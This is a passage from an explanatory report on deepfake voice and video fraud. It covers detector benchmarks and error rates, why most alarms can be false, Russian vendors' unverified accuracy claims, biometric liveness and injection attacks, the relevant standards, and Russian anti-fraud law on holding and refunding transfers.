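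Most current detectors are neural networks that learn from examples which clues to use. Developers supply many recordings labelled "real" or "fake" and repeatedly adjust the network so its scores move closer to the labels. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth round of the main public competition in detecting fake speech. The competition's training material contained 18,797 genuine recordings and 163,560 fakes, from 400 speakers. The organisers' own two detectors, RawNet2 and AASIST, turn four seconds of sound into one score. Most of the strongest entries started instead from a large speech model that had already learned general patterns from unlabelled recordings.

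Nobody specifies which differences the network should use. Eight speech generators produced all the fakes in that training set, so a network could do well by learning the traces those eight leave. The organisers therefore used 16 other attacks in the final test.

Video detectors examine single frames, changes between frames, or whether the lips match the sound. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that most detectors assume a fake lasts for the whole video and affects only the face. When a video mixed real and fake faces, accuracy was 31% lower. A video meeting with one fake director among real colleagues would be such a mixture.

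### Two kinds of error

The false alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings that a detector marks as fake. The miss rate is the share of fakes that it passes as genuine. (The ASVspoof organisers use "miss" the other way round, for genuine speech that the detector rejects.)

Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the program raises an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. At that threshold, a detector with an EER of 5% would wrongly flag 5 of 100 genuine recordings and pass 5 of 100 fakes.

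Researchers find that threshold after the test, when they know which recordings are fake. A bank cannot do this for calls it has yet to receive. The winning entry in the less restricted part of ASVspoof 5 had an EER of 2.59%, but at the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, it would have accepted every fake, because all its scores fell on the "genuine" side. Rescaling the scores would correct this, but that requires recordings like those the detector will receive.

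### How detectors do on unfamiliar material

The EERs below come from *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025), *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026), Wang and colleagues, and Chandra and colleagues. A detector that guessed at random would have an EER of 50%.

| Detector | Test material | EER |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR-AASIST | ASVspoof 2021, speech with telephone compression | 0.82% |
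| XLSR-SLS | CFAD, Chinese speech | 13.06% |
| MoLEx | In-the-Wild, English speech | 0.03% |
| MoLEx | ADD 2022, adverse conditions | 31.94% |
| Best entry | ASVspoof 5 | 2.59% |
| AASIST | ASVspoof 5 | 29.12% |
| AASIST | CFAD, Chinese speech | 49.11% |
| AASIST | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 55.22% |

MoLEx is almost perfect on one collection and wrong about a third of the time on another, so a single test result is a poor guide to how a detector will do on other recordings. A low error rate on "real-world" recordings can also be out of date. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an equal error rate (EER) of 1.20% for a large speech model on In-the-Wild, but that collection dates from 2022, before most of today's commercial cloning services.

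Deepfake-Eval-2024 is closer to what the public meets. It contains 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free checking service. Chandra and colleagues scored detectors on the same scale as in the head-turning experiment, where 0.5 means guessing. The best freely available audio detector managed 0.58 and the best video detector 0.63. On their original test sets, all six had scored between 0.87 and 1.00. (The paper puts the average fall for video at 50%, though the figures in its own table work out at about 41%.)

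Training on similar material made the free detectors much more accurate. After the researchers retrained them on 60% of the collection, the best accuracy on the rest was 86% for audio and 75% for video. The best commercial products reached 89% and 78%.

The commercial audio result probably overstates how well the detectors work. When the team could not trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had an audible sign of forgery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it, a rule that favours commercial detectors. But people had submitted many of the recordings because they could not tell whether they were real, so the collection is probably harder than an average day's calls and messages. The products tested also date from December 2024, and both they and the fakes have had two years to improve.

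A more recent result shows that a detector can catch nearly all fakes and still raise many false alarms. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a detector entered in that year's ImageCLEF competition. It caught 97% of the organisers' standard fakes and 100% of those made by other participants, but wrongly flagged 11.25% of genuine recordings from a source that was new to it.

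### Phone lines, noise and new generators

A codec compresses speech so that a call uses less data. A traditional narrowband line also cuts off sound above about 4,000 hertz, removing any trace the voice generator left there. The first row of the table shows that a good detector can still work despite this. But *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* found that a detector using its full set of measurements became unstable on narrowband lines. With only four measurements, all of the first formant, error rates were nearly constant across seven line conditions. The paper recommends these four for explaining to an investigator why a recording looks fake, not for use as a detector on their own.

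Newer codecs that use neural networks cause more trouble because many speech generators build their output with the same kind of component. A genuine voice sent through such a codec can therefore carry similar traces to a fake one. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that detection got sharply worse under compression. The most fragile detectors were those whose developers had used real speech passed through a codec as a stand-in for fakes. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that detection can fail badly while the call still sounds good, so good sound quality doesn't show that the detector is working.

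Background noise reduced the accuracy of Chandra and colleagues' retrained audio detectors by 7.7%. Adding music, which is easy and common, reduced it by 17.9% and made the detectors miss many more fakes. Accuracy was also 7.2% lower for languages other than English. These results don't include a figure for Russian speech on a Russian phone line, which a bank in Moscow would need.

Each new generator can produce fakes that existing detectors miss. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), neither Deepfake-Eval-2024 nor two older benchmarks include speech from Dia2, Maya1 or MeloTTS, three recent systems. For video, Chandra and colleagues found that two detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technology behind OpenAI's Sora. Retraining narrowed the gap to 5.4%. But developers can only retrain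 a detector after collecting examples of the new fakes, while fraudsters can use a generator the day it comes out.

Fraudsters can also alter a fake to get it past a detector. ASVspoof 5 included sound filters designed to do this, and the organisers' later evaluation, *ASVspoof 5: Evaluation of Spoofing, Deepfake, and Adversarial Attack Detection* (2026), found that they made detection worse. For pictures, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most free detectors.

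### The Russian tools

On 1 July 2026 Vedomosti reported that the Interior Ministry was testing AI to identify deepfakes. Nakanune.ru's *Цифровой щит МВД* (2026) attributes the news to Yevgeny Artyomov, deputy head of one of the ministry's departments, who told TASS about a program meant to help officers quickly tell real videos and voice messages from fraudsters' fakes. Govorit Moskva, retelling the Vedomosti story, mentioned the tests in its headline but did not name the developer, describe the test material or give an error rate.

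The ministry's forensic centre makes fakes with the latest software and sends them to every expert in the country for practice, its deputy head, Anastasia Gromova, told the St Petersburg legal forum (Govorit Moskva, *МВД обучает криминалистов распознавать дипфейки*, 2026). These fakes, mixed with genuine recordings from real cases, would make a good test for detection software.

Sberbank's detector, Aletheia, runs on mobile phones. Stanislav Kuznetsov told Vesti in June that it could identify a fake within minutes and handle several faces, different lighting and different backgrounds. He gave no accuracy figure. The bank had invited people at its session of the St Petersburg economic forum to install Aletheia and help improve it. Such a trial can show how often the app flags genuine calls as fake, but it is a poor way to measure how many deepfakes the app misses, because few of the volunteers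 will receive one while they have it installed.

MTS AI claims 97.5% accuracy for its system, which recognises replaced faces and voices. www1.ru's *MTS AI System* lists its intended uses as moderating content, verifying people in video conferences and stopping fake requests in a company's name. The article describes no test and doesn't specify whether the 97.5% applies equally to real and fake material. This matters because a program that labelled everything genuine would also be 97.5% accurate on a test set with 2.5% fakes.

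VisionLabs, the face recognition company that counted 900 unique deepfakes, described its detector in slides for a government working group, *Практический опыт VisionLabs в области выявления дипфейков* (Deshkina, 2026). The slides describe a fraudster who called a bank through its web application to confirm an identity by video. The bank's operator did not recognise the deepfake and approved the transactions. VisionLabs then installed a detector that checks one to three frames during the call. People can also use the detector by forwarding a suspicious video message to a bot, which replies with a verdict.

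The slides claim accuracies of 96% to 99.7% but don't describe the test material. One of these figures measures how often real people are correctly recognised, so the false alarm rate would be between 0.3% and 4%, a wide range for anyone planning to screen thousands of customers. In June, Ferra.ru's *В России разработали детектор, определяющий дипфейки* (2026) reported 99.3% accuracy "in test conditions" for a VisionLabs tool that also identifies the program used to make a fake.

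| Tool | Claimed accuracy | Published about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Ministry's program | None in Govorit Moskva's report | Tests under way in July 2026 |
| Sberbank's Aletheia | None in Kuznetsov's interview | Volunteers tried it on their own phones |
| MTS AI's system | 97.5% | No test described by www1.ru |
| VisionLabs' detectors | 96–99.7% | Bank and messenger uses described, but not the test material |

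These claims could be true, since the best detectors reach such figures on favourable material. But a buyer should ask for the false alarm rate and the miss rate separately, measured on recordings from their own phone lines or video service.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose MTS AI's figure holds for both real and fake calls, and a phone company uses such a detector on a million calls, 100 of them fake. The detector catches 97.5% of the fake calls, or about 98. It also wrongly flags 2.5% of the 999,900 genuine calls, or about 25,000, so only about one alarm in 257 is correct.

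In general, let *p* be the share of calls that are fake, *d* the share of fakes the detector catches and *f* its false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are correct is then *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When fakes are this rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the miss rate. For even half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2.5% to about 0.01%.

The result changes if the company tests only suspicious calls. The example below uses the same detector with invented numbers of calls and fakes.

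| Calls tested | Number | Fakes among them | Fakes caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 98 | 25,000 | 0.4% |
| Someone asks for money or a code | 10,000 | 90 | 88 | 248 | 26% |
| The request is also unusual for that caller | 1,000 | 80 | 78 | 23 | 77% |

Narrowing the selection makes a useless alarm fairly good, but it leaves 20 fakes untested. Most of the improvement comes from paying attention to the request, which a person can do without software.

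A less accurate detector does worse at every stage. The best retrained free audio detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 wrongly flagged 12.2% of genuine recordings and missed 18.2% of fakes. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 122,000 of the million calls, and even in the last row only 37% of its alarms would be correct.

Live calls add another difficulty because false alarms accumulate. Many audio detectors judge a few seconds at a time, and a five-minute call contains 75 four-second pieces. If each piece had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 85% of genuine calls would set off at least one. The real share would be lower because errors on the same voice tend to go together. A developer can also require several alarms in a row, but this delays the warning while the fraudster keeps talking. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little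 attention to how much speech to examine, how often to update the score and how many false alarms to accept.

### When a detector is worth using

A detector is most useful to an organisation that can easily check an alarm. If a bank's software flags a video call, the bank can hold the transfer and ring the customer on the number in its records. A false alarm then takes a few minutes to clear up. Detectors also suit investigators, who have a recording, time to run several detectors and other evidence to compare with the result. A newsroom or a governor's press office can use the software to choose which suspicious videos a specialist should see first.

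*Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) analyses speech for signs of phone fraud as the conversation unfolds, whether or not the voice is real. The paper recommends that alarms prompt a review instead of cutting off the call. A phone company that blocked calls automatically might disconnect 25,000 people to stop 98 fraudsters.

Detection software helps private individuals least. An app that takes minutes to give a result is slower than hanging up and ringing back, and a clean result proves little. The fake may come from a generator the app's developers haven't seen, or the voice may be human. The caller could be an impostor who sounds like the boss, or a real friend repeating a fraudster's story. The detector would then be right that no AI was involved, but the money would still go to the fraudster. If a program on Irina's computer had marked the Friday call as genuine, she would have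 had just as much reason to ring her director.

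## Protecting face and voice login

A fraudster who uses a copied face or voice to log in as someone else has to get past a bank's software rather than a frightened relative. The software usually checks separately whether a living person is present and whether that person is the customer. Ringing back on a known number doesn't prevent this fraud, because nobody contacts the customer before the software accepts or rejects the login.

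### What happens during a check

Suppose Oleg installs his bank's app on a new phone, and the app asks to see his face.

1. **Capture.** The phone's camera takes a few pictures or a short video.
2. **Liveness check.** Software tests whether the sample comes from a living person present at that moment. It may look for depth and skin texture while Oleg does nothing, or tell him to blink or turn his head.
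3. **Comparison.** Other software turns the face into a list of numbers, much like the speaker embedding in voice cloning, and scores how close it is to the list stored when Oleg enrolled.
4. **Threshold.** The bank has set a minimum score. Raising it keeps out more strangers but also rejects Oleg more often, for instance in bad light.
5. **Decision.** The app lets Oleg in, refuses him, asks him to try again or demands a second factor, which is a separate proof such as a PIN.

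A voice login works the same way with a microphone, and its liveness check may ask the customer to read out random numbers.

The comparison can't replace the liveness check, because a good photograph of Oleg should match him. Kamil Malinka, the Brno researcher, told Šlerka that a good enough fake has the same characteristics as the original, so "biometrics alone has no chance of detecting deepfakes". He also doesn't consider liveness checks or deepfake detectors reliable enough against current attacks.

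### In front of the camera or behind it

In a presentation attack, a fraudster shows a fake face to the camera or plays a fake voice to the microphone. In an injection attack, the fraudster replaces what the camera or microphone captured with fake data before the software extracts the features it will compare. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, lists both among nine points where someone can attack a biometric system.

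Fraudsters can use the same deepfake in a presentation attack or an injection attack. If they present it by playing it on a tablet in front of the phone, the camera also records the tablet's glare and flatness. An injected deepfake has no such traces.

| Where the attack enters | What the fraudster does | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Registers their own face under the customer's name | Strict proof of identity before anyone adds or changes a record |
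| Capture | Presents a photo, screen, mask or loudspeaker | Liveness check |
| Between capture and comparison | Injects a picture, video or sound | Checks on the camera, the app and the data itself |
| Comparison | Relies on a fake that resembles the customer | Second factor, since a higher threshold won't stop a close copy |

The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes two kinds of defence against injection. One looks for the method of injection, such as a program that imitates a camera. *Virtual camera detection* (2025), which deals with video injected into remote biometric systems, appears from its title to take this approach. The other examines the injected material, as a deepfake detector does. A bank needs both, because the first can work even when the fake is flawless, and the second can work when the fraudster uses an unknown injection method.

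Better liveness checks have probably made injection more attractive. Kévin Carta, director of CLR Labs, told European biometrics specialists in 2024 that the best checks easily recognise a fake on a screen, which gives attackers a reason to look for a way round them, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that the specialists also worry about scale, because an attacker who can get altered data into a system can repeat the process many times, whereas someone has to hold up each mask or tablet.

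(The same article forecasts more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. The figure comes from a market report and buyers' guide that Biometric Update produced with a research firm, and it counts attacks, not opened accounts.)

The specialists think a camera could sign each picture cryptographically, so that the bank would notice a replacement, but they don't expect this to become compulsory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras are still unprotected. In Russia, Valery Konyavsky of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology has announced work on "interactive reflex biometrics" to tell a living person from a deepfake, RT reported on 30 November. The name suggests a test of involuntary reactions, which a live deepfake would have to imitate at the right moment.

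### How laboratories measure resistance

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the long-standing benchmark for presentation attacks, according to ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. A laboratory makes several kinds of fake and presents each kind to the liveness check many times. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one kind that the check accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine samples that the check rejects as fakes.

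Testers calculate the first rate separately for each kind of fake because an average can hide the weak spot. If no printed photo out of 100 passes but 8 masks out of 100 do, the average is 4%, but a fraudster who knows that masks work better will use one and succeed 8% of the time. The standard also defines a rate for the whole system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate. It counts only fakes that both pass the liveness check and match the victim's record, so it is the closest to what a bank wants to know.

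Software that stops all 150 fakes in a laboratory test could still have a true error rate of about 2%. The standard prescribes how to test and report but sets no pass mark, so laboratories have added their own test levels. At the American laboratory iBeta, Level 1 covers cheap fakes such as printed photos, and Level 2 covers more elaborate ones such as masks.

T-Bank, one of Russia's largest banks, is asking suppliers what they would charge for data in these two formats to train and test its liveness check, CNews reported on 26 November. *«Т-Банк» хочет научить ИИ отличать лицо клиента от его копии с 3D-принтера* (Antipov, 2026) describes the material as images of people and three-dimensional masks, and stresses faces made on a 3D printer. Masks and photos are presentation attacks, and a model trained on them may be unable to detect a deepfake that never passed through the camera, so CNews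 goes too far when it writes that a liveness model can accurately tell even the most sophisticated deepfake from a real person. The enquiry also doesn't show that anyone has attacked T-Bank with a printed face.

Injection attacks had no comparable document until 26 November 2024, when the European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), usually called CEN/TS 18099. It defines the attacks and explains how to plan a test, including a test of whether legitimate users still get through. It does not cover presentation attacks or the cryptographic parts of a device, according to the Swedish standards institute SIS's page for its edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026).

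Injection testing seems to use different measures. The ISO/IEC draft, which builds on the European text, uses BPCER and the false non-match rate, the share of genuine samples that fail to match their owner's record. But its list of abbreviations has no injection counterpart to APCER. An annex bases the verdict on whether testers find and exploit a weakness, and on a rating of the attack. The European specification very probably works the same way. A percentage would mean less for injection, since an attack that works once may work on every later try until the bank fixes the weakness.

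| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testing against presentation attacks | Current edition from 2023 |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Testing against injection attacks | Published in 2024, valid in Sweden since February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | International successor to CEN/TS 18099 | First working draft in April 2025, still in development in July 2026 |
| ETSI TS 119 461 | Proving identity remotely | Already requires tests of injection detection |

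In July 2026, CEN/TS 18099 was still the only formal specification in operation for detecting biometric injection attacks, according to Biometric Update. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), is still provisional, though, with comments due by November 2026. The international version began with a vote that closed on 25 December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*. ISO also lists a framework for testing deepfake detection in biometric systems, but it doesn't assess the security of a whole system.

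A European specification doesn't bind a Russian bank, which can nevertheless ask its suppliers for the same evidence.

### Recent test results

Such evidence is scarce. Deshkina's slides for VisionLabs report that the Centre of Biometric Technologies tested the company's algorithms under Russian standards, including the national version of ISO/IEC 19795-1, which covers how well a system recognises people. The slides give no error rates from those tests and do not mention ISO/IEC 30107-3 or CEN/TS 18099.

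*Ghost Attack* (2026) is a laboratory study of a presentation attack that could threaten biometric kiosks and indoor security systems. The researchers set the false match rate, the share of strangers the comparison accepts by chance, at 1% or 5%. A bank should use a far stricter setting. The liveness models wrongly rejected fewer than 6.67% of the genuine images, and models built to spot blended faces rejected none of them.

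These low rates are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers made the genuine images by displaying existing photographs on a laptop and photographing the screen with a phone. An ordinary test would count a face on a laptop screen as an attack. Liveness models that accept more than 93% of such images might also accept a fraudster's screen, unless the researchers had adjusted them to this set-up. The pictures also matched the right people at a high rate, which shows why a bank can't rely on face comparison alone. According to the paper, experiments with living people would not change its main conclusions, but a bank would still need to test living people to measure properly how many real customers it will turn away.

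Recent evidence on voice login is indirect. The clones in *MiniMax-Speech* matched their speakers about as well as real recordings did, and Tang and Groh expect bank voice checks to accept some clones that people would reject. Both findings concern voice matching, and neither experiment tested a liveness check. A good one might still stop those clones. Until a bank can show that its liveness check stops clones on its own phone line, it should treat a matching voice as only a hint of the caller's identity and ask for another proof before it moves money.

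### The Unified Biometric System

Russia's Unified Biometric System stores face and voice records and compares them with new samples when people use banks and public services. Authorised organisations collect the records, and people can also enrol or update their records remotely. Face unlock on a phone is separate from this system. The phone compares the face with a record it stores itself, and a fraudster would normally need to have the phone.

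The Centre of Biometric Technologies, which runs the system, told RIA Novosti on 2 September that the system checks for a match and confirms that a living person is in front of the device, rather than a photograph, a recording or a digital substitution. It said "sensitive scenarios" need additional confirmation but named neither the scenarios nor the kinds of confirmation, so a customer can't tell from this whether a large transfer would require a PIN, a text-message code or nothing more. Six days later, in comments that RT relayed, the Centre added that outward likeness isn't enough and that a deepfake by itself gives no access to a bank account or state service.

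These are an operator's assurances about its own system, given without test results. "By itself" also leaves out the most important case, in which a fraudster has both a deepfake and the confirmation code. The Centre acknowledged that a malicious app can reach messages, confirmation codes and banking apps on a phone. RIA's headline, that fraudsters will not be able to use a voice recording as biometrics, is stronger than the quotation below it, which only rules out simply copying a recording and using it as a "universal digital key".

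In June 2026 Russia's digital development ministry drafted a decree to widen the use of biometrics for remote financial services and qualified electronic signatures, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Such a signature has the legal force of a handwritten one, so an impostor who obtained it could sign contracts as well as move money. On 6 October Zulfiya Kakhrumanova, deputy chair of the Bank of Russia, called biometrics the most secure way to identify people, according to RIA Novosti. She may be right even though the Interior Ministry considers attempts to bypass biometrics especially dangerous. Criminals can easily trick people into revealing passwords and codes, and they will target biometrics when these replace them.

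Fraud can also begin at enrolment. If a stranger enrols their own face under Oleg's name, they will pass both the liveness check and the face comparison when they log in as him. A draft doctrine on cybercrime, which the digital development ministry published in July, calls for a mechanism to prevent such substitution when people enrol or update their records, whether remotely or at the organisations that collect them. The draft also proposes that the state, financial organisations, telecom operators and digital platforms help to fill the database of faces. This would provide more records to compare against, but false records could enter in more places. RIA Novosti's headline said that Russia will create the mechanism, but the article said only that it may.

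### A recorded phrase and the November warning

In May 2026 the Interior Ministry's cybercrime department described a scheme that exploits fear of biometric theft. A caller claims to be from a clinic, an insurer, a phone company or a state body and asks the victim to repeat a prepared phrase to "confirm data". The victim then hears that criminals have already used the recording to log in to services or issue a power of attorney, and must act at once to save their money. www1.ru's *Your voice has already been stolen* reports that, according to the ministry, the phrase alone gives no access to bank accounts or to Gosuslugi, the public services portal, because a simple recording from a phone call doesn't activate biometric systems. The caller wants to frighten the victim into sending money, reading out codes or installing a malicious app.

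The May statement doesn't conflict with the warning that RIA Novosti reported in November, because it concerns an old recording used on its own, while the warning concerns attempts to bypass a check with AI tools. If a bank asks Oleg to read out 4-7-1-9, a recording of him agreeing to replace an insurance policy is useless, but a clone made from that recording could read the numbers. Neither statement covers whether the bank would accept the clone.

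The May statement gives another reason to doubt the ministry's March 2025 advice to avoid saying "yes" to strangers. In May the ministry told people to hang up as soon as someone threatens prosecution or a biometric leak. A fraudster could even cite the November warning to make the story about a stolen voice more believable.

### Whether anyone has got through

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that a deepfake got past the Unified Biometric System or a Russian bank's automatic face or voice login. The closest candidate is the video call in Deshkina's slides, in which a deepfake fooled a bank clerk. The slides identify the bank only as being in the CIS, a group of former Soviet states. The case is evidence against relying on unaided clerks, but it provides little evidence about biometric software.

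Kazakhstan has better evidence. Its financial regulator confirmed that attackers had used deepfakes to get past banks' biometric checks, the Atyrau newspaper Ak Zhaiyk reported in *Мошенники научились обходить биометрию в казахстанских банках с помощью дипфейков* (2026). The cases were isolated and occurred over the past three years. The regulator blamed mainly the institutions themselves for not meeting its security requirements, which include:

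- at least three random tasks during the check, such as blinking or turning the head;
- a match of at least 95% with the reference picture;
- a lock after three failed attempts;
- protection against emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone, and against generated video in place of the camera's picture.

The regulator considers these rules sufficient, but it wrote them, so it has a reason to prefer that view, and it gave no number of cases or losses. Random tasks should stop a prepared recording, but the live face swaps that Firc and colleagues tested could reproduce such movements. The 95% figure, like a voice similarity score, is hard to interpret without the software's name. Of the four rules, protection against a replaced camera picture most directly targets injected deepfakes.

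| Place | What the source reports | Strength as evidence of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Warning about attempts, November 2026 | No case or count |
| Unnamed bank in the CIS | Clerk approved a deepfake on a video call | Vendor's account of a human error |
| Kazakhstan | Isolated bypasses over three years | Regulator's confirmation, without figures |
| Hong Kong | Fraudulent accounts opened with deepfakes and stolen documents | Police case, reported second-hand |
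| India | Warning about deepfakes against face checks, June 2026 | No confirmed loss |

In the Hong Kong case, Šlerka writes, a network that police broke up in 2025 caused losses of $193 million across all its activities. Deepfakes helped it open accounts in other people's names, perhaps to launder money. A criminal with such an account doesn't have to break into an existing customer's account.

The Indian authorities used stronger language than the Russian ministry, warning that criminals were using deepfakes to get past face authentication and liveness checks, with facial data collected through social engineering and video calls. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud* classes this as a hazard, meaning plausible future harm, because the advisory reported no actual harm. AI wrote both the summary and the classification. The Indian warning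 is therefore no stronger evidence of successful theft than the Russian one.

The lack of a confirmed Russian case is only weakly reassuring, because banks have little reason to announce that their login failed, and a customer whose money disappears may never learn which check the thief passed. Kazakhstan's cases became public because journalists sent the regulator a question.

### What attempt limits and a second factor change

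Suppose 2% of fakes pass a bank's liveness check, and 90% of those also match the customer's record. Each try then has a 1.8% chance of success (0.02 × 0.90). If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − 0.018)ⁿ, or about 8.7% for five tries.

The table adds attempt limits and a second factor. Its figures are invented, including the 10% chance that the fraudster can obtain the second factor, which is the same whether or not the fake works.

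| Rule | Chance of getting into one account | Accounts opened if fraudsters target 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 1.8% | 18 |
| Three tries, then a lock | 5.3% | 53 |
| Five tries | 8.7% | 87 |
| Three tries a day for 30 days | 80.5% | 805 |
| Three tries, then a lock, plus a second factor | 0.53% | about 5 |

A limit on login attempts gives little protection if it resets every night, because an attacker can try again the next day. A limit for each customer also doesn't stop a gang from trying once on every customer in a stolen list, so the bank has to count attempts by device and connection as well.

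Real tries are seldom independent. If the liveness check always catches a particular fake, five tries are no better than one. A fraudster who improves the fake after each refusal will succeed more often than the table shows. If the liveness check misses a particular injected fake every time, the chance of passing the check rises from 2% to 100%, and a single try succeeds 90% of the time. A limit of three tries then gives almost no protection, but the second factor still cuts the chance of success to 9%.

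The second factor has to be separate for this to work. A code sent to a phone does not stop an attacker whose malicious app already reads the phone's messages, and many people read codes out to callers.

Limits on attempts also lock out some genuine customers. With a BPCER of 5% and a false non-match rate of 2%, a genuine attempt fails 6.9% of the time, so a limit of three attempts would lock out about 330 customers per million logins if failures were independent. The true number would be higher, because someone with a poor camera tends to fail every time. These customers need another way to log in, but if the bank restores access after a phone call and a date of birth, that route is easier for a fraudster to defeat than the face check.

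### What to do

For a customer like Oleg, the most useful step is to make sure his face or voice is never enough on its own. If the bank offers a separate PIN or password for payments, he should turn it on and not store it on his phone. If the bank lets him confirm payments by voice, he should turn that off or set a low limit. He should also follow the Centre's advice not to install unknown APK files, which are Android apps from outside the official store, or give apps permissions they don't need.

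People can't keep their faces secret, but they can refuse to let a stranger record their face or voice. In January 2026 the ministry's press service warned that any request for biometric data from unknown people is a sign of fraud, www1.ru reported. That includes a caller who asks someone to turn their head for the camera or read out a row of numbers. Anyone whose bank notifies them of a login or a new biometric record they don't recognise should ring the number on the bank's official website and have their accounts blocked.

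The bank can do more than the customer. Before buying a face or voice check, it should ask for an independent laboratory's figures on how often each kind of fake is accepted (APCER) and how often real people are rejected (BPCER). It should also ask for a separate report on injection attacks. All of these results should be for the version it will install. The bank's defences should also work together. In one installation for opening accounts and confirming transactions, VisionLabs combined a liveness check, protection against virtual cameras and a deepfake detector.

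Banks should require a separate proof of identity whenever someone logs in from a new phone, changes a biometric record or sends an unusually large sum. For the largest transfers, a clerk can call the customer on a number that has been on file for some time. Malinka similarly recommends limiting payments authorised by voice alone. The same rules should apply when a clerk checks a face on a video call, because the one detailed case from the region involved such a check.

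Banks should also record how many fakes they detect, how many pass the liveness check, how many pass the comparison and how many end in theft. If the Centre and the banks gave the ministry those four numbers, it could include them in its next warning.

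## Stopping a transfer and acting after a loss

A bank can easily stop a payment while the money is still in the customer's account, but it can do very little once a stranger has withdrawn it. Most of the protections in Russian law therefore apply before or during the payment. Their main legal basis is Law No. 161-FZ on the national payment system. The latest major amendments are in Law No. 210-FZ of 26 June 2026, known as the second anti-fraud package. Its most important rules on refunds start only on 1 March 2027, according to *Anti-Fraud 2.0* (2026), a guide to the law by the law firm Pepeliaev Group.

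| Protection | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new loans | Law No. 31-FZ of 2024 | Available since March 2025 |
| Trusted person who confirms payments | Agreement with the bank | Terms depend on the bank |
| Check for signs of fraud | Law No. 161-FZ, Article 8 | In force since July 2024 |
| Two-day hold on transfers to known fraudsters | Law No. 161-FZ, Article 8 | In force since July 2024 |
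| Waiting period for loans | Law No. 9-FZ of 2025 | In force since September 2025 |
| Refund if the bank ignored the two-day hold | Law No. 161-FZ, Article 8 | In force since July 2024 |
| Six-hour hold on other suspicious transfers | Law No. 210-FZ | Starts in March 2027 |
| Refund from a phone company, or after a malware theft | Law No. 210-FZ | Starts in March 2027 |

### Before anyone calls

Anyone can use the Gosuslugi portal, free of charge, to bar lenders from giving them a new consumer loan. If a lender ignores the ban, it can't demand repayment. The ban ends only some time after a person asks to lift it, so a caller can't talk someone into removing it and borrowing in the same conversation. The ban doesn't cover mortgages, and it would not have stopped the gold company's deputy director in Krasnoyarsk from borrowing from acquaintances.

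A trusted person is a relative or friend who has to approve certain payments before the bank makes them. Customers should ask their bank which payments this covers and what happens if the trusted person doesn't answer. This works particularly well against a clone of a relative's voice. If a mother has chosen her son and a fraudster calls her in his voice, the bank asks the real son to approve the payment. It fails if the fraudsters have deceived the trusted person too.

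### While the payment is waiting

Before each transfer, a bank must look for signs that the customer is not paying voluntarily. The Bank of Russia sets the list, which it lengthened from January 2026. Among other things, the bank checks whether:

- the recipient is in the central bank's database of fraudulent transfers;
- someone has used the same device in an earlier theft;
- the amount, time or place is unusual for this customer;
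- the customer received unusual calls or messages before the payment.

None of these checks depends on how the caller sounded, so a better voice clone doesn't make them less useful.

If the recipient is in the database, the bank must hold the transfer for two days, even if the customer confirms it. For the other signs of fraud, the bank stops the transfer and asks the customer about it, but generally has to send the money once the customer confirms. *Banks will be obliged to reimburse customers for money stolen by fraudsters* (Aksyutina, 2023) reported the signing of the law that introduced the two-day hold. The rules took effect on 25 July 2024, slightly later than the date given in *Banks must check all transfers by individuals for fraud from July 1* (Aksyutina, 2024).

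From March 2027, a bank will also be able to wait six hours after the customer confirms a suspicious payment. Pepeliaev Group describes the wait as a right of the bank, so a customer can't count on it.

Since 1 September 2025, borrowers have had to wait four hours to receive a consumer loan of 50,000 to 200,000 roubles and 48 hours for a larger one, with some exceptions. They can cancel the loan during the wait. Since the same date, banks have had to check cash machine withdrawals for signs of fraud, and the Bank of Russia credits these measures with reducing large thefts. From October 2027, borrowers will receive notices of new loans on Gosuslugi, according to the Bank of Russia's *Notices about new loan agreements to be sent via Public Services portal* (2026). If a fraudster borrowed through someone's account, that person would then have a better chance of finding out in time to cancel.

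A two-day wait is effective against fraud that depends on panic, but much less so against callers as patient as those who kept the Moscow pensioner busy for a month, because they can wait out the delay.

### Who bears the loss

A fraudster can use a cloned voice to persuade a mother to pay, or to pass her bank's voice check and empty her account without her involvement. Her chance of a refund is very different in the two cases, even though the loss may be the same.

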